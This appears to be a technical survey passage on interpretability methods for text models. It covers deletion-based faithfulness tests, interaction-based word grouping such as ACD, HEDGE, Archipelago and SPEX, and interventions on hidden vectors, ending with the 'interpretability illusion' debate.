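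Raw deletion scores are hard to compare between models because some models' outputs can fall further than others'. Suppose two classifiers both give a review 0.95, and deleting every word lowers the first's output to 0.40 and the second's to 0.05. A drop of 0.45 is 82% of the first model's range but only 50% of the second's. Short explanations, however accurate, will also score low if the model has many redundant clues. Ranking explanations by raw score across models can therefore favor those of fragile models over more faithful ones.

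Sun cites Edin and colleagues (2025), who normalise the area over the deletion curve so that researchers can compare scores across models and individual texts. One natural scale runs from the lowest to the highest score that any deletion order would get on the same model and text. Finding these limits exactly is impractical for long texts, since even ten words have more than 3.6 million orders. The regrouping test doesn't need this correction because it compares groups within one text and one model.

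### Softer deletion in current language models

Most of these experiments used classifiers, but today's chatbots are decoder-only models, which generate one token at a time from the text before it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined deletion tests for such models, using Llama and Mistral models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and a larger Llama model. The test measures how much deletion changes the whole distribution of next-token probabilities.

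They started from an earlier "soft" test that was meant to avoid inputs with whole words cut out according to a ranking. Each word has an importance score *s* between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, the test keeps the word's input vector with probability *s* and otherwise sets it to zero. For soft comprehensiveness it keeps the vector with probability 1 − *s*, so important words tend to disappear. If Δ is the resulting change in the output distribution and Δ₀ is the change when every vector is zero, the scores are

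soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ)/Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ/Δ₀.

Higher scores are better for both. A zeroed vector is still unlike anything in ordinary text, so the soft version only partly answers the first objection.

Huang and Chan found that the test favours explanation methods with high average scores. For example, method A might give the words in a four-word text scores of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, while method B gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Both rank the words in the same order, but the sufficiency test keeps 2.3 words on average for A and 3 for B. The output will usually stay closer to the original under B because more text is left. The comprehensiveness test removes more words for B, which gives B the advantage again.

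Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. With π = 0.575, method A needs no change (α = 1), while method B needs α = 2, since squaring its scores gives those of A. The two methods then get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0 to 1 and use the area under the resulting curve. After the correction, their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was best overall on sufficiency.

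They also run the test in two ways, either letting the model compute new attention weights for the damaged text or freezing the weights from the original text. The difference matters for redundant words. A model might attend mainly to "superb" and use "wonderful" only when "superb" is missing. With new weights, deleting "superb" would seem harmless. Frozen weights would prevent the switch and could reveal which word the model used originally.

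The soft test decides separately whether to remove each word, a weakness for token groups that the correction doesn't address. If "superb" and "wonderful" each have a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. The film classifier's score falls by 0.55 when both are removed and by 0.02 when only one is, so the expected fall is 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.15. Making one random decision for the whole group would raise this to 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.28, while removing the same number of words on average. Repeating that test with the words grouped differently would show whether the difference depends on how the words are grouped.

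Good deletion scores don't guarantee a useful explanation in these models either. Sun describes a study of five language models that tested whether highlighted words show which part of the supplied text an answer came from. Highlights that scored well on faithfulness didn't necessarily show this, and all the methods tested were sensitive to the position of the relevant passage and the length of the text. A group near the start or end of a prompt could therefore look important partly because of its position, so it is worth matching position in the random groups even when the words alone seem to explain the group's importance.

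## Groups computed from changes in the output

An analyst can also group words directly by their effects on the output, instead of clustering hidden states and then testing the clusters by deletion. The pictures look much the same, with trees over the words of a sentence or loops around sets of words. But two words are grouped because they affect the output jointly, whether or not their vectors are similar. These groups come much closer to showing what the model relies on, although the choices made in each method still affect the picture.

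### How ACD scores and joins phrases

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which draws a tree of phrases and scores each phrase's contribution to the prediction. To score a phrase, ACD works through the network layer by layer, splitting each layer's output into two parts that add up to it. β is the part ACD credits to the phrase, and γ is everything else. At the last layer before softmax, β is the phrase's contribution to the raw score of a class.

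The splitting rule depends on the type of layer:

- A layer with weights *W* and bias *b* turns β into *W*β and γ into *W*γ. The phrase also receives a share of the bias, |*W*β| / (|*W*β| + |*W*γ|).
- A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, turns β into ReLU(β). The rest of the real output, ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β), goes to γ.
- A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several values, keeps β and γ at the positions it chose in the real computation.

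Suppose a tiny network receives 2 from "good" and −3 from "not", adds a bias of 5, applies a ReLU and subtracts 5. The output is −1, the sum of the two words' values. To score "good", ACD gives it two fifths of the first bias, so β is 4 and γ is 0. The ReLU changes neither. The final −5 goes entirely to β, so "good" gets a contribution of −1. The same procedure gives "not" a contribution of 0.

This result is odd because the network only adds the two words. A network that added them without the detour through 5 and −5 would have the same output, but ACD would give the words 2 and −3. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists ACD's scoring rule among those that lack implementation invariance, the property that networks with identical outputs get identical explanations. Methods that use only a model's outputs have this property automatically.

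To build the tree, ACD starts with the highest-scoring single words and tries to extend each by one neighbouring word. It ranks the extensions by

score(extended phrase) − score(original phrase)

and adds the best ones to the tree, continuing until it has included every word. In the toy example from the paper, "very" strengthens "good", and "not" then turns "very good" into a negative phrase.

Singh and colleagues call this difference an interaction score, but it doesn't subtract the added word's own score, as the interaction formula in the previous section does. If "superb" always adds 3 to the output, extending "a" to "a superb" raises the score by 3 even though the words don't interact. A phrase can therefore enter the tree just because it contains one strong word. The tree also depends on which class the analyst chooses, since an extension that raises the score for "negative" may lower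 the score for "positive".

### What the ACD experiments found

Singh and colleagues used ACD to diagnose a mistake by an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. The LSTM called a negative film review positive. In the tree, "a great ensemble cast" correctly gets a positive score, and a longer phrase about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary correctly gets a negative one. The score is wrong only where the tree joins the two phrases. This suggests that the LSTM erred in combining them, which one could test by running it on each phrase alone and on both together.

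They also tested ACD with 11 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class. In the first task, students saw explanations of two models' predictions and had to pick the more accurate model. The weaker model was a copy of the stronger one with some weights shuffled, which lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on film reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% on handwritten digits, and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet photographs. Each student made 36 comparisons, divided among ACD and three other methods.

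With film reviews, the students did better than chance only with ACD and with contextual decomposition, the same scoring approach without a tree. The difference between these two was not significant, so there is little evidence that the tree helped. With photographs, the students did better than chance only with ACD, but its advantage over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. With digits, ACD did about as well as the other methods.

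In the second task, the students ranked four explanations of the same prediction by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than all the others for reviews and photographs, averaging 3.5 out of 4 for photographs. All the predictions in this task were correct and came from the better model, so the students' trust was well placed, but the task couldn't show whether ACD would have helped them notice a wrong prediction.

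A final experiment used adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make the model misclassify it. Singh and colleagues compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after five kinds of attack on images of digits. The correlations were 0.59 to 0.76 for ACD, and 0.13 to 0.26 when they used the same merging procedure but scored groups by blanking out pixels. They conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of the image and ignores noise. But stability alone doesn't show that the tree is faithful, because the attacks changed the model's answer, and an explanation of that answer should change somewhere too. The scores in the tree may well have changed while the order of merging stayed similar.

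### Should a phrase's score depend on its context?

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that ACD's score for a phrase depends on the words around it. To measure what combining two phrases adds, one must subtract what each contributes on its own. In "not good", for example, the score for "good" on its own shouldn't already include the effect of "not".

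The problem appears in the tiny network, where "good" has a contribution of −1 after "not". If a word with the value 0 replaces "not", "good" receives the whole first bias, so β is 7 before the final subtraction and the contribution of "good" is 2. Yet the network handles "good" in exactly the same way in both cases.

Simple deletion has the same problem. Removing "interesting" from "not interesting" makes a review less negative, so "interesting" gets a negative score. Jin and colleagues address this by averaging over contexts, a method they call sampling and occlusion (SOC). A language model supplies different words for the ten positions next to the phrase. For each of 20 such samples, they mask the phrase and record the change in the output, then average the changes. A second version, SCD, applies the same idea inside contextual decomposition.

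The table shows results on short film reviews. The "words" columns give the correlation between a method's word scores and the weights of a simple linear classifier. The "phrases" columns give the correlation between its phrase scores and human ratings of how positive each phrase is.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the phrase | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
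| Running the phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Sampling contexts clearly helps with BERT, but with the LSTM it hardly improves on running the phrase alone. GradSHAP matches SCD on BERT's phrases even though it is additive and can't represent any interaction, so a high score in this test doesn't show that a method has found interactions.

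The test also measures agreement with people and with another classifier, not with the behaviour of the model under study. If BERT misread a phrase, a faithful explanation would disagree with the human rating. People ranked SOC's pictures significantly above ACD's for trust, but this is also evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The phrases in these film-review pictures came from grammatical trees supplied with the dataset, so their shape is not evidence about the model. For a second task, identifying relations between people and organisations, the researchers built the trees by clustering instead.

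Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context-independent scores describe a model's average behaviour. Measuring how much "not" changes the usual effect of "good" requires that average. The average is less suitable for finding out whether the model relied on "good" in one particular review, where the context matters.

### Splitting a sentence from the top

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a method that starts with the whole text and divides it into smaller and smaller pieces. HEDGE measures the interaction between the two sides of every possible cut and cuts where the interaction is weakest. It repeats this on the resulting pieces until only single words remain. To score a piece, it runs the model on that piece alone and subtracts the highest output for any other label from the output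 for the predicted label.

One reason to work from the top down is that errors accumulate during merging. The first merges compare many small pieces, and a mistake there affects every larger group built from them. Chen and colleagues show this with the phrase "a waste of good performance". Their method joins "waste" and "good" only at the last step when it works upwards, but finds "waste of good" at an intermediate step when it works downwards.

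Three-word phrases give another reason to split large groups rather than build up from small ones. Suppose a model classifies "far from good" as negative only when all three words are present. No pair of these words has an effect by itself, so a method that scores small groups separately has no basis for combining them into the phrase. If a method starts with the complete phrase, any split removes the effect, which shows that the words belong together.

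Chen and colleagues describe their splitting rule as cutting at the weakest interaction, but their formula chooses the lowest value, so it selects a strongly negative interaction over one of zero. In the previous section's film example, "superb" and "wonderful" can stand in for each other and have an interaction of −0.51. HEDGE would separate spans like these before spans with no interaction.

HEDGE was tested on an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT. When the top 20% of words were deleted from short reviews, BERT's probability for its original label fell by an average of 0.479 with HEDGE's ranking and 0.464 with a ranking made by deleting one word at a time. On longer reviews, the drops were 0.411 and 0.335. But these tests used only the scores of single words at the bottom of the tree, so they don't test the groups.

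In a second test, Chen and colleagues took the highest-scoring phrase in each text and put its words back in random places. BERT's predicted probability fell by 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on longer ones. For the LSTM, the corresponding drops were 0.020 and 0.050 with HEDGE's phrases, and 0.015 and 0.038 with ACD's. Scattering the words of any phrase damages a sentence, so the test needed a comparison with randomly chosen phrases of the same length.

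Nine crowdworkers also tried to guess the LSTM's prediction from the top word or phrase of each explanation. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 68% with ACD, and 85% with LIME, which scores single words. Phrases seem to help a little, but much depends on how the method chooses them.

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, repeats an example from Chen and colleagues in which an LSTM misclassifies a review because it misses the interaction between "never" and "fails". HEDGE's tree shows this, but ACD's doesn't. However, the evidence that the LSTM missed the interaction comes from HEDGE itself. A simple check would have been to run the model on the review with both words, without "never", without "fails", and without either.

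### Hyperedges from interactions

Trees made of neighbouring words can't show that "not" at the start of a sentence works together with "good" at the end. A hyperedge can, because it may join any set of words. To find such sets, most methods begin with the interaction of two words, *i* and *j*, and average it over different selections *S* of the other words:

*I*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*S*) [*f*(*S* with both) − *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S* with *j*) + *f*(*S*)].

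Here *f*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present, and *w*(*S*) is the weight given to *S*. The methods differ mainly in their choice of *S* and *w*.

| Method | Other words present | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | every possible selection | equal total weight for each size of selection |
| Banzhaf interaction index | every possible selection | equal weight for each selection |
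| HEDGE (for phrases) | selections from neighbouring phrases | as for Shapley |
| Archipelago | all of them, or none | half each, after squaring |

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presented a method called Archipelago. It measures interactions in only two contexts, which avoids an exponential number of model runs. If it reuses results, it needs *n*² + *n* + 2 runs for *n* words, or 422 for 20 words. It squares the interactions, so it doesn't distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that replace each other.

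Archipelago then merges all pairs that share a word. If "not" interacts with "good" and "good" with "cast", all three words end up in one group. Tsang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that when three words interact jointly, every pair among them interacts too, but two overlapping pairs can also interact without any joint effect of all three words. The merging works like single linkage and also tends to form chains. For their pictures of reviews, Tsang and colleagues used the three strongest pairs, so the groups also depend on that number.

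Archipelago also separates how strongly words interact from what the group contributes. "Bad" and "awful" both make a review negative, but their interaction is positive because either word is nearly enough to make the review negative by itself. A picture coloured by interaction would make the pair look like praise, so Archipelago colours a group by the output when only that group is present, minus the output when every word is absent. If the groups don't overlap and the method has found all the interactions, these contributions add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for an empty one.

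On BERT, the contributions had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of phrases, compared with 0.79 for SOC and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. These figures cover only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The Shapley index's low correlation confirms that the index measures something other than whether a phrase is positive, so the result isn't a fault of the index.

A test with invented functions of 40 inputs comes closer to checking reliance, because the interactions are known. Archipelago ranked the true pairs perfectly in all four functions, while the other methods did about as well as guessing in three of them. Those three contain rules that apply only when, for example, 20 particular inputs all have their original values. Tsang and colleagues say they chose functions to suit the contexts Archipelago examines, and this is one of them. The test shows that the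 method works as designed, but not that most interactions in trained models are of this kind.

Later work still compares its methods with Archipelago. *H-Sets* (2026) searches for interacting sets in image classifiers using the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For a fair comparison, it fixes the number of sets at five for both methods. The person drawing the picture chooses this number in advance, much as they would choose the cut height in a dendrogram.

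### Sparse interactions in long texts

A review of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five words, too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore assume that only a few sets matter. They write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words, and look for the few terms with large Fourier coefficients. For a pair of words, the coefficient is a quarter of the pair's average interaction over all selections of the other words. If "not" and "good" were the only words considered, the previous section's interaction of 0.75 would give a coefficient of about 0.19.

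SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and does this in three different ways. Since few coefficients are large, most bins that contain a large coefficient contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then changes the masks systematically, which flips the sign of each coefficient in a pattern that depends on its set of words. It identifies the set from this pattern using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals.

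The sets of interacting tokens that SPEX finds may overlap, unlike the groups in a cut dendrogram. In "not good or funny", SPEX can find one interaction between "not" and "good" and another between "not" and "funny".

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs further. It masks words at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. The next table gives the approximate number of model runs, calculated from the formulas and settings in the papers.

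| Method | 100 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 10,100 | 90,300 |
| SPEX | 25,500 | 31,600 |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 | 4,900 to 19,700 |

Archipelago looks only for pairs in two contexts, so its count isn't directly comparable with the others. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX is as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Thousands of runs for a single explanation are practical with a small classifier, but take a lot of compute with a large language model.

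Both research teams measure faithfulness by how well the recovered interactions predict the model's output on new random masks. They score the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. On texts of up to about 1,000 words, Kang and colleagues found SPEX up to 20% more faithful than methods that score single words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear model with one weight per word. On inputs of hundreds of words with a limited number of model runs, SPEX often did no better than LASSO, so its advantage depends on having enough runs.

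These results are good evidence that interactions affect the outputs, but random masks are an unusual test. Each mask removes about half the words, so nearly all masked versions of a 300-word review keep between 120 and 180 words, and none is close to the original. An explanation could predict the model's outputs on these texts well and still be wrong about the effect of removing two words from the full review.

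The removal tests help with this because they start from the complete text. Both teams used the interactions they recovered to choose the words whose removal should change the output most. ProxySPEX's choices changed it over 20% more than LASSO's. This shows that interactions help find influential words, though it doesn't test each group of words separately.

In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identifies them as a pair that works together. Masking "never" switches the classifier's score to negative, which supports the pairing. In another example, a question that requires information from several articles, SPEX picks out, from 128 sentences, the same three that human annotators had marked as necessary.

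Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that an interaction between four words, both mentions of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the familiar version of the puzzle too well. This is plausible, and rewording the story without changing its logic could test it.

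Butler and colleagues observed that when an interaction is large, the terms for its smaller parts are usually large too. In their tests on sentiment and image captions, when they left one word out of an important set, the remaining set was also important over 80% of the time. Part of this pattern comes from the mathematics, which weakens it as evidence for drawing interactions as a tree. Suppose a model's output is 1 when "not" and "good" are both present and 0 otherwise. Its Fourier coefficients for "not", for "good" and for the pair all have the same size, 0.25, so their measure would find a perfect hierarchy even though neither word does anything alone.

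### Similarity and interaction in the same review

A short review, "Great cast, plot not good", illustrates the difference between the two kinds of grouping. Suppose a classifier's raw score for "positive" gains 1 from "Great" and 2 from "good", and loses 5 when "not" and "good" are both present. The total is −2, so the classifier labels the review negative. Suppose also that the classifier gives similar vectors to words of a similar type, as in these invented figures.

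| Pair | Cosine similarity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| "Great" and "good" | 0.85 | 0 |
| "cast" and "plot" | 0.80 | 0 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.50 | −5 |
| every other pair | below 0.50 | 0 |

Clustering by similarity with single linkage first joins "Great" with "good", then "cast" with "plot". It adds "not" to the two adjectives later, at a distance of 0.50. A cut at 0.40 gives the groups "Great good", "cast plot" and "not". These groups make sense as word types, but they separate the one pair that the classifier combines.

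Grouping by the size of the interaction joins "not" and "good" first. All remaining interactions are 0, so they give no basis for further merges. A program that has to produce a complete tree would still join "Great", "cast" and "plot" in some order, and a reader could easily take those merges as seriously as the first one. An accurate picture of this classifier would have one loop around "not good" and leave the other words ungrouped.

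Similarity and interaction can also agree. They would if "not" and "good" had the closest vectors, as in the first section's example. This agreement would be worth reporting, but the evidence of reliance would still come from the interaction.

Two other methods produce similar pictures for different purposes. SHypX explains networks whose input is already a hypergraph, such as a set of people linked by the groups they belong to. It selects the parts of that input that matter for a prediction, and its evaluation uses fidelity, which measures how the selection affects the prediction. The hyperedges come with the data, so there is no need to justify how they were drawn, whereas with a sentence someone first has to decide which words form a hyperedge.

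For each token in an image transformer, ULTra makes a relevance map showing which parts of the image influenced that token, then clusters the maps into a tree. The clustering again groups by similarity, in this case putting similar maps together, but two patches could draw on the same part of an image and still have opposite effects on the label. ULTra's trees are therefore evidence about where tokens get their information, and a separate test is needed to show what the output relies on.

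### Choices the results still depend on

The methods above use different fillers for missing words. HEDGE uses a padding token, Archipelago an underscore, and SPEX a token for unknown words. In the previous section's "not good" example, the interaction was 0.75. If another filler raised the output for the sentence without either word from 0.50 to 0.80 and the other outputs stayed the same, the interaction would rise to 1.05. A group that appears with only one filler therefore depends more on the filler than on the sentence.

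Most of the methods also save time by ignoring some interactions. HEDGE considers only neighbouring phrases, and ACD extends phrases only by adjacent words, so their groups always consist of consecutive words and tend to look grammatical even when the scores are poor. Random trees over consecutive words would be a useful comparison. SPEX relies on only a few interactions being large, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when this isn't true.

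Another weakness of greedy methods is that they never undo a step. If ACD grows a phrase in the wrong direction or HEDGE makes a bad cut, every later step in that branch starts from the mistaken grouping.

The previous section's warning about scoring deletion-based methods by deletion applies to most of these methods. Chen and colleagues noticed the problem in their own test, where scoring words by deleting them one at a time did surprisingly well when only a few words were removed, sometimes better than HEDGE. They suspect this is because the method selects words by nearly the same criterion as the test. SPEX and ProxySPEX are tested on new masks, so they can't succeed by memorising the answers, but the new masks alter the input in the same way as the old ones. A stronger test would replace "not good" with "rather dull" or "quite good" and check whether the recovered interactions predict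 the new outputs.

Even a correct interaction score doesn't show how the model computes the interaction. Two classifiers could give identical outputs for every possible deletion, even if one combines "not" and "good" in an early layer and the other does so just before the readout. Butler and colleagues removed attention heads instead of words, and found interactions between heads in a Llama model that helped them remove more heads than LASSO could. A dendrogram of hidden states may lead readers to think that the similarity between two word vectors matters, but removing a head doesn't show whether it does.

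## Changing the vectors inside the model

If a model treats "not" and "good" as one unit at some layer, swapping their two vectors at that layer should make little difference to the output. An analyst can test this by swapping the vectors and then running the remaining layers.

### Removing the differences within a group

The test has two simple versions. In centre replacement, the analyst replaces every vector in a group with the group's average. In member exchange, the analyst swaps the vectors of two group members. The analyst then does the same with matched random groups and compares how much the output changes.

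| Change for the pictured group | Change for random groups | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| small | large | the output depends little on the differences within the group |
| small | small | these vectors hardly matter at this layer, however one groups them |
| large | large | the model uses the differences between tokens, including those within the group |
| large | small | the picture joins tokens that the model needs to keep apart |

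The first row most favours the picture, but a tight group can produce that result even in a model that handles every token separately. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine *c* each lie √((1 − *c*)/2) from their average, which is 0.32 for a cosine of 0.8 and 0.63 for a cosine of 0.2. Centre replacement therefore moves the vectors of a dissimilar random pair about twice as far as those of a tight pair, and larger moves usually disrupt the output more. A second control moves the group's own vectors by 0.32 in random directions. If this changes the output more than centre replacement does, the model probably doesn't use the particular differences within the group.

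The test's result also depends on the layer. Fu drew the sentiment model's trees from the last layer of a RoBERTa classifier, where only the class token affects the output, so nearly all the groups would pass the test trivially. The test is just as uninformative for a classifier that sums all the token vectors before a linear readout, because replacing vectors with their average doesn't change the sum.

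Even if the output clearly stays the same when vectors move within their groups, this shows only that the model doesn't need the differences within each group. To show that the grouping matters, the analyst also has to move vectors towards other groups, for example by moving the vector for "good" towards that of a word in another group. If the probability of "negative" stays at 0.90 when vectors move within their groups but drops to 0.60 when they move equally far towards other groups, the output depends on which group a vector belongs to.

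A failed test doesn't show that the model handles the words separately. A layer that detects a negation followed by an adjective combines the two words, but it depends on the difference between their vectors, so it would fail if both positions held the same average vector. Centre replacement tests whether words are interchangeable, while the interaction scores in the previous section measure whether the model combines them.

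### Cluster centres in a bracket-matching model

A group can also pass a test on one set of inputs and fail it on another. Friedman and colleagues showed this with small transformers trained to continue strings of brackets. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and were trained on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The researchers tested them on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

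The models seem to solve the task in two steps. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors that determine its attention weights. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and clustered the keys and queries separately with k-means. During testing, they replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre. In another version, they kept only the few directions in which the vectors vary most (the top singular vectors). They checked how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original.

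| Test strings | Accuracy of the original model | Agreement with the simplified models |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with new bracket types | 100% | nearly 100% with only 4 of 32 dimensions |
| New structures | nearly 100% | clearly lower |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | clearly lower |

Both kinds of simplification showed this pattern across three training runs. The original model generalised almost perfectly to new structures, so anyone who predicted its behaviour from the simplified version would have underestimated it.

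Nearly every fresh string from the training distribution has a structure the model hasn't seen, because ten pairs of brackets can nest in 16,796 ways and many of the strings are longer. Results on these strings were almost identical to those on long strings with new structures. The familiar-structure set contained no string longer than 30 tokens, so agreement there was high partly because the examples were easy.

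A picture of the clusters would have been persuasive, because with 16 clusters the queries grouped largely by depth, and the nearest cluster of keys usually had the same depth. But some clusters didn't separate depths that differ by two, and the clusters didn't show how the model picks the most *recent* bracket at the right depth. The lengths of the vectors may help with this, because they increase with position, but a picture based on cosine similarity would leave them out.

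The errors also fit the finding by Lampinen and colleagues that some signals are much stronger than others. The keys and queries clearly show whether a depth is odd or even. The simplified models mostly preserved this distinction but lost some finer information about depth, so they tended to attend to positions that were off by an even number of steps. The simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

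A third simplification left the vectors unchanged and put all the attention on the highest-scoring position. This matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the largest weight but gave other positions enough weight to make the prediction wrong. An analyst who looked only at the largest weight would have overestimated the model.

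Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time by reducing its keys and queries to their main directions. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. There was no visible gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket.

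The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. It was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby characters. For one head, keeping only 16 of 64 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of a name and copy what came next, which requires precise attention.

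In one further test, models translated commands such as "turn thrice" into actions. The models simplified by clustering had no visible gap on commands that combined "jump" with other words, although the models had seen that verb only by itself in training. Earlier work had found that models that generalise well on this task represent "jump" close to the other verbs, so that similarity may well reflect how they use the word. There was a small gap on commands longer than those in training.

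These clusters differ from the ones in a token-grouping picture because they come from many inputs and replace only keys and queries. The researchers also simplified one component at a time and worked with small models. They suggest that fitting the clusters to more varied data might narrow the gaps, although weak signals could still get lost. A similar precaution for a picture of one sentence is to repeat the test on variations of that sentence. Averaging "not" and "good" might be harmless in "The film was not good" but change the answer for "The film was not only good but moving".

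### Merging tokens for speed

Engineers sometimes replace similar vectors with their average to save computation. Bolya and colleagues proposed token merging for image transformers in 2022. At each layer, the method merges pairs of patches with similar key vectors, so later layers have fewer tokens to process. Accuracy often falls only slightly, and later work has adapted the idea to other models.

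Merging patches requires a correction to the attention scores. If ten identical patches and one different patch all get the same score, the ten together receive 10/11 of the attention, or 91%. After merging, they would count as one token and receive only 50%. Bolya and colleagues add the logarithm of the number of merged patches to the merged token's score, which restores the 91%.

When accuracy barely drops after similar patches are merged, the model evidently didn't need many of the differences between them for that benchmark. But this is weak evidence that it relies on the groups. A photograph of a bird may contain fifty patches of sky that can be merged harmlessly because the model makes little use of any of them. Merging patches that are already nearly identical also hardly changes the computation.

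A model's accuracy can also stay the same after merging while its answers change. If it gets 85 of 100 images right both before and after, as many as 30 answers may have changed, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. To learn about the model, researchers should therefore report how often the merged and original versions agree, and compare this with the agreement when random pairs are merged at the same rate.

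### Unusual vectors and compensation

Centre replacement can give the model a vector it would never compute itself. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71, compared with 0.95 for two vectors with a cosine of 0.8. A normalisation layer can correct the length, but the average may still point in a direction that no real token has. Part of any change in the output may then come from this unusual vector rather than from the loss of differences within the group. Member exchange uses real vectors but puts them at the wrong positions.

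A small change in output is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the model can compensate. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often partly compensated. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that this self-repair is incomplete, varies a lot between prompts, and comes partly from the final normalisation.

Normalisation can partly compensate for removing a component, even if no other component changes its output. Suppose two attention heads each add 3 to the first coordinate of a hidden state, giving the vector (6, 4). Scaling this vector to length 1 makes its first coordinate 0.83. Without one of the heads, the vector is (3, 4), and its first coordinate after scaling is 0.60. The head supplied half of the first coordinate before scaling, but removing it lowers the scaled value by only 28%.

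Redundancy causes similar problems. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes how Voita and colleagues removed 79% of a translation model's attention heads and lost at most 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Many of those heads would have seemed unimportant when tested one at a time, although the model can't work if all its heads are removed.

As in Huang and Chan's deletion tests, it helps to run the centre-replacement test twice, once normally and once with the later attention weights fixed. Here it also helps to fix the normalisation factors in the second run. If centre replacement changes the output only in the second run, the model uses the differences within the group but can adjust when they are missing. Both results are worth reporting because the fixed run is artificial.

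### Interventions that use a silent pathway

An intervention can also succeed through a part of the model that normally does nothing. Makelov and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 about methods that change only one direction of a hidden state. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended these methods in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They had developed one such method, distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from examples.

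To replace a hidden state's content along a direction *v* of length 1, the researcher takes the hidden states *a* and *b* for two inputs and computes

*a* + ((*b* − *a*)·*v*) *v*.

The rest of *a* stays as it was. If the output changes to the one expected for *b*, the direction seems to carry the relevant information.

The argument uses a tiny network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit affects the output in ordinary use, because the first has no weight and the second is always 0. For inputs 1 and 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we replace the first state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the second state's, the first state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, but only because the intervention switches on the second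 unit.

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an illusion because the direction combines a unit that varies but has no effect with one that could have an effect but never varies. To test for this, they remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero and repeat the intervention with what remains. If the effect becomes much smaller, they call the original result an illusion.

Wu and colleagues reply that this check also rejects good explanations. The direction (0, 0, 1) selects exactly the unit that carries the signal, and an intervention along it changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of this direction that later weights don't ignore is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, an intervention along that part alone raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. They conclude that networks ordinarily spread information over several units in this way, and that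 "illusion" is the wrong word for these cases.

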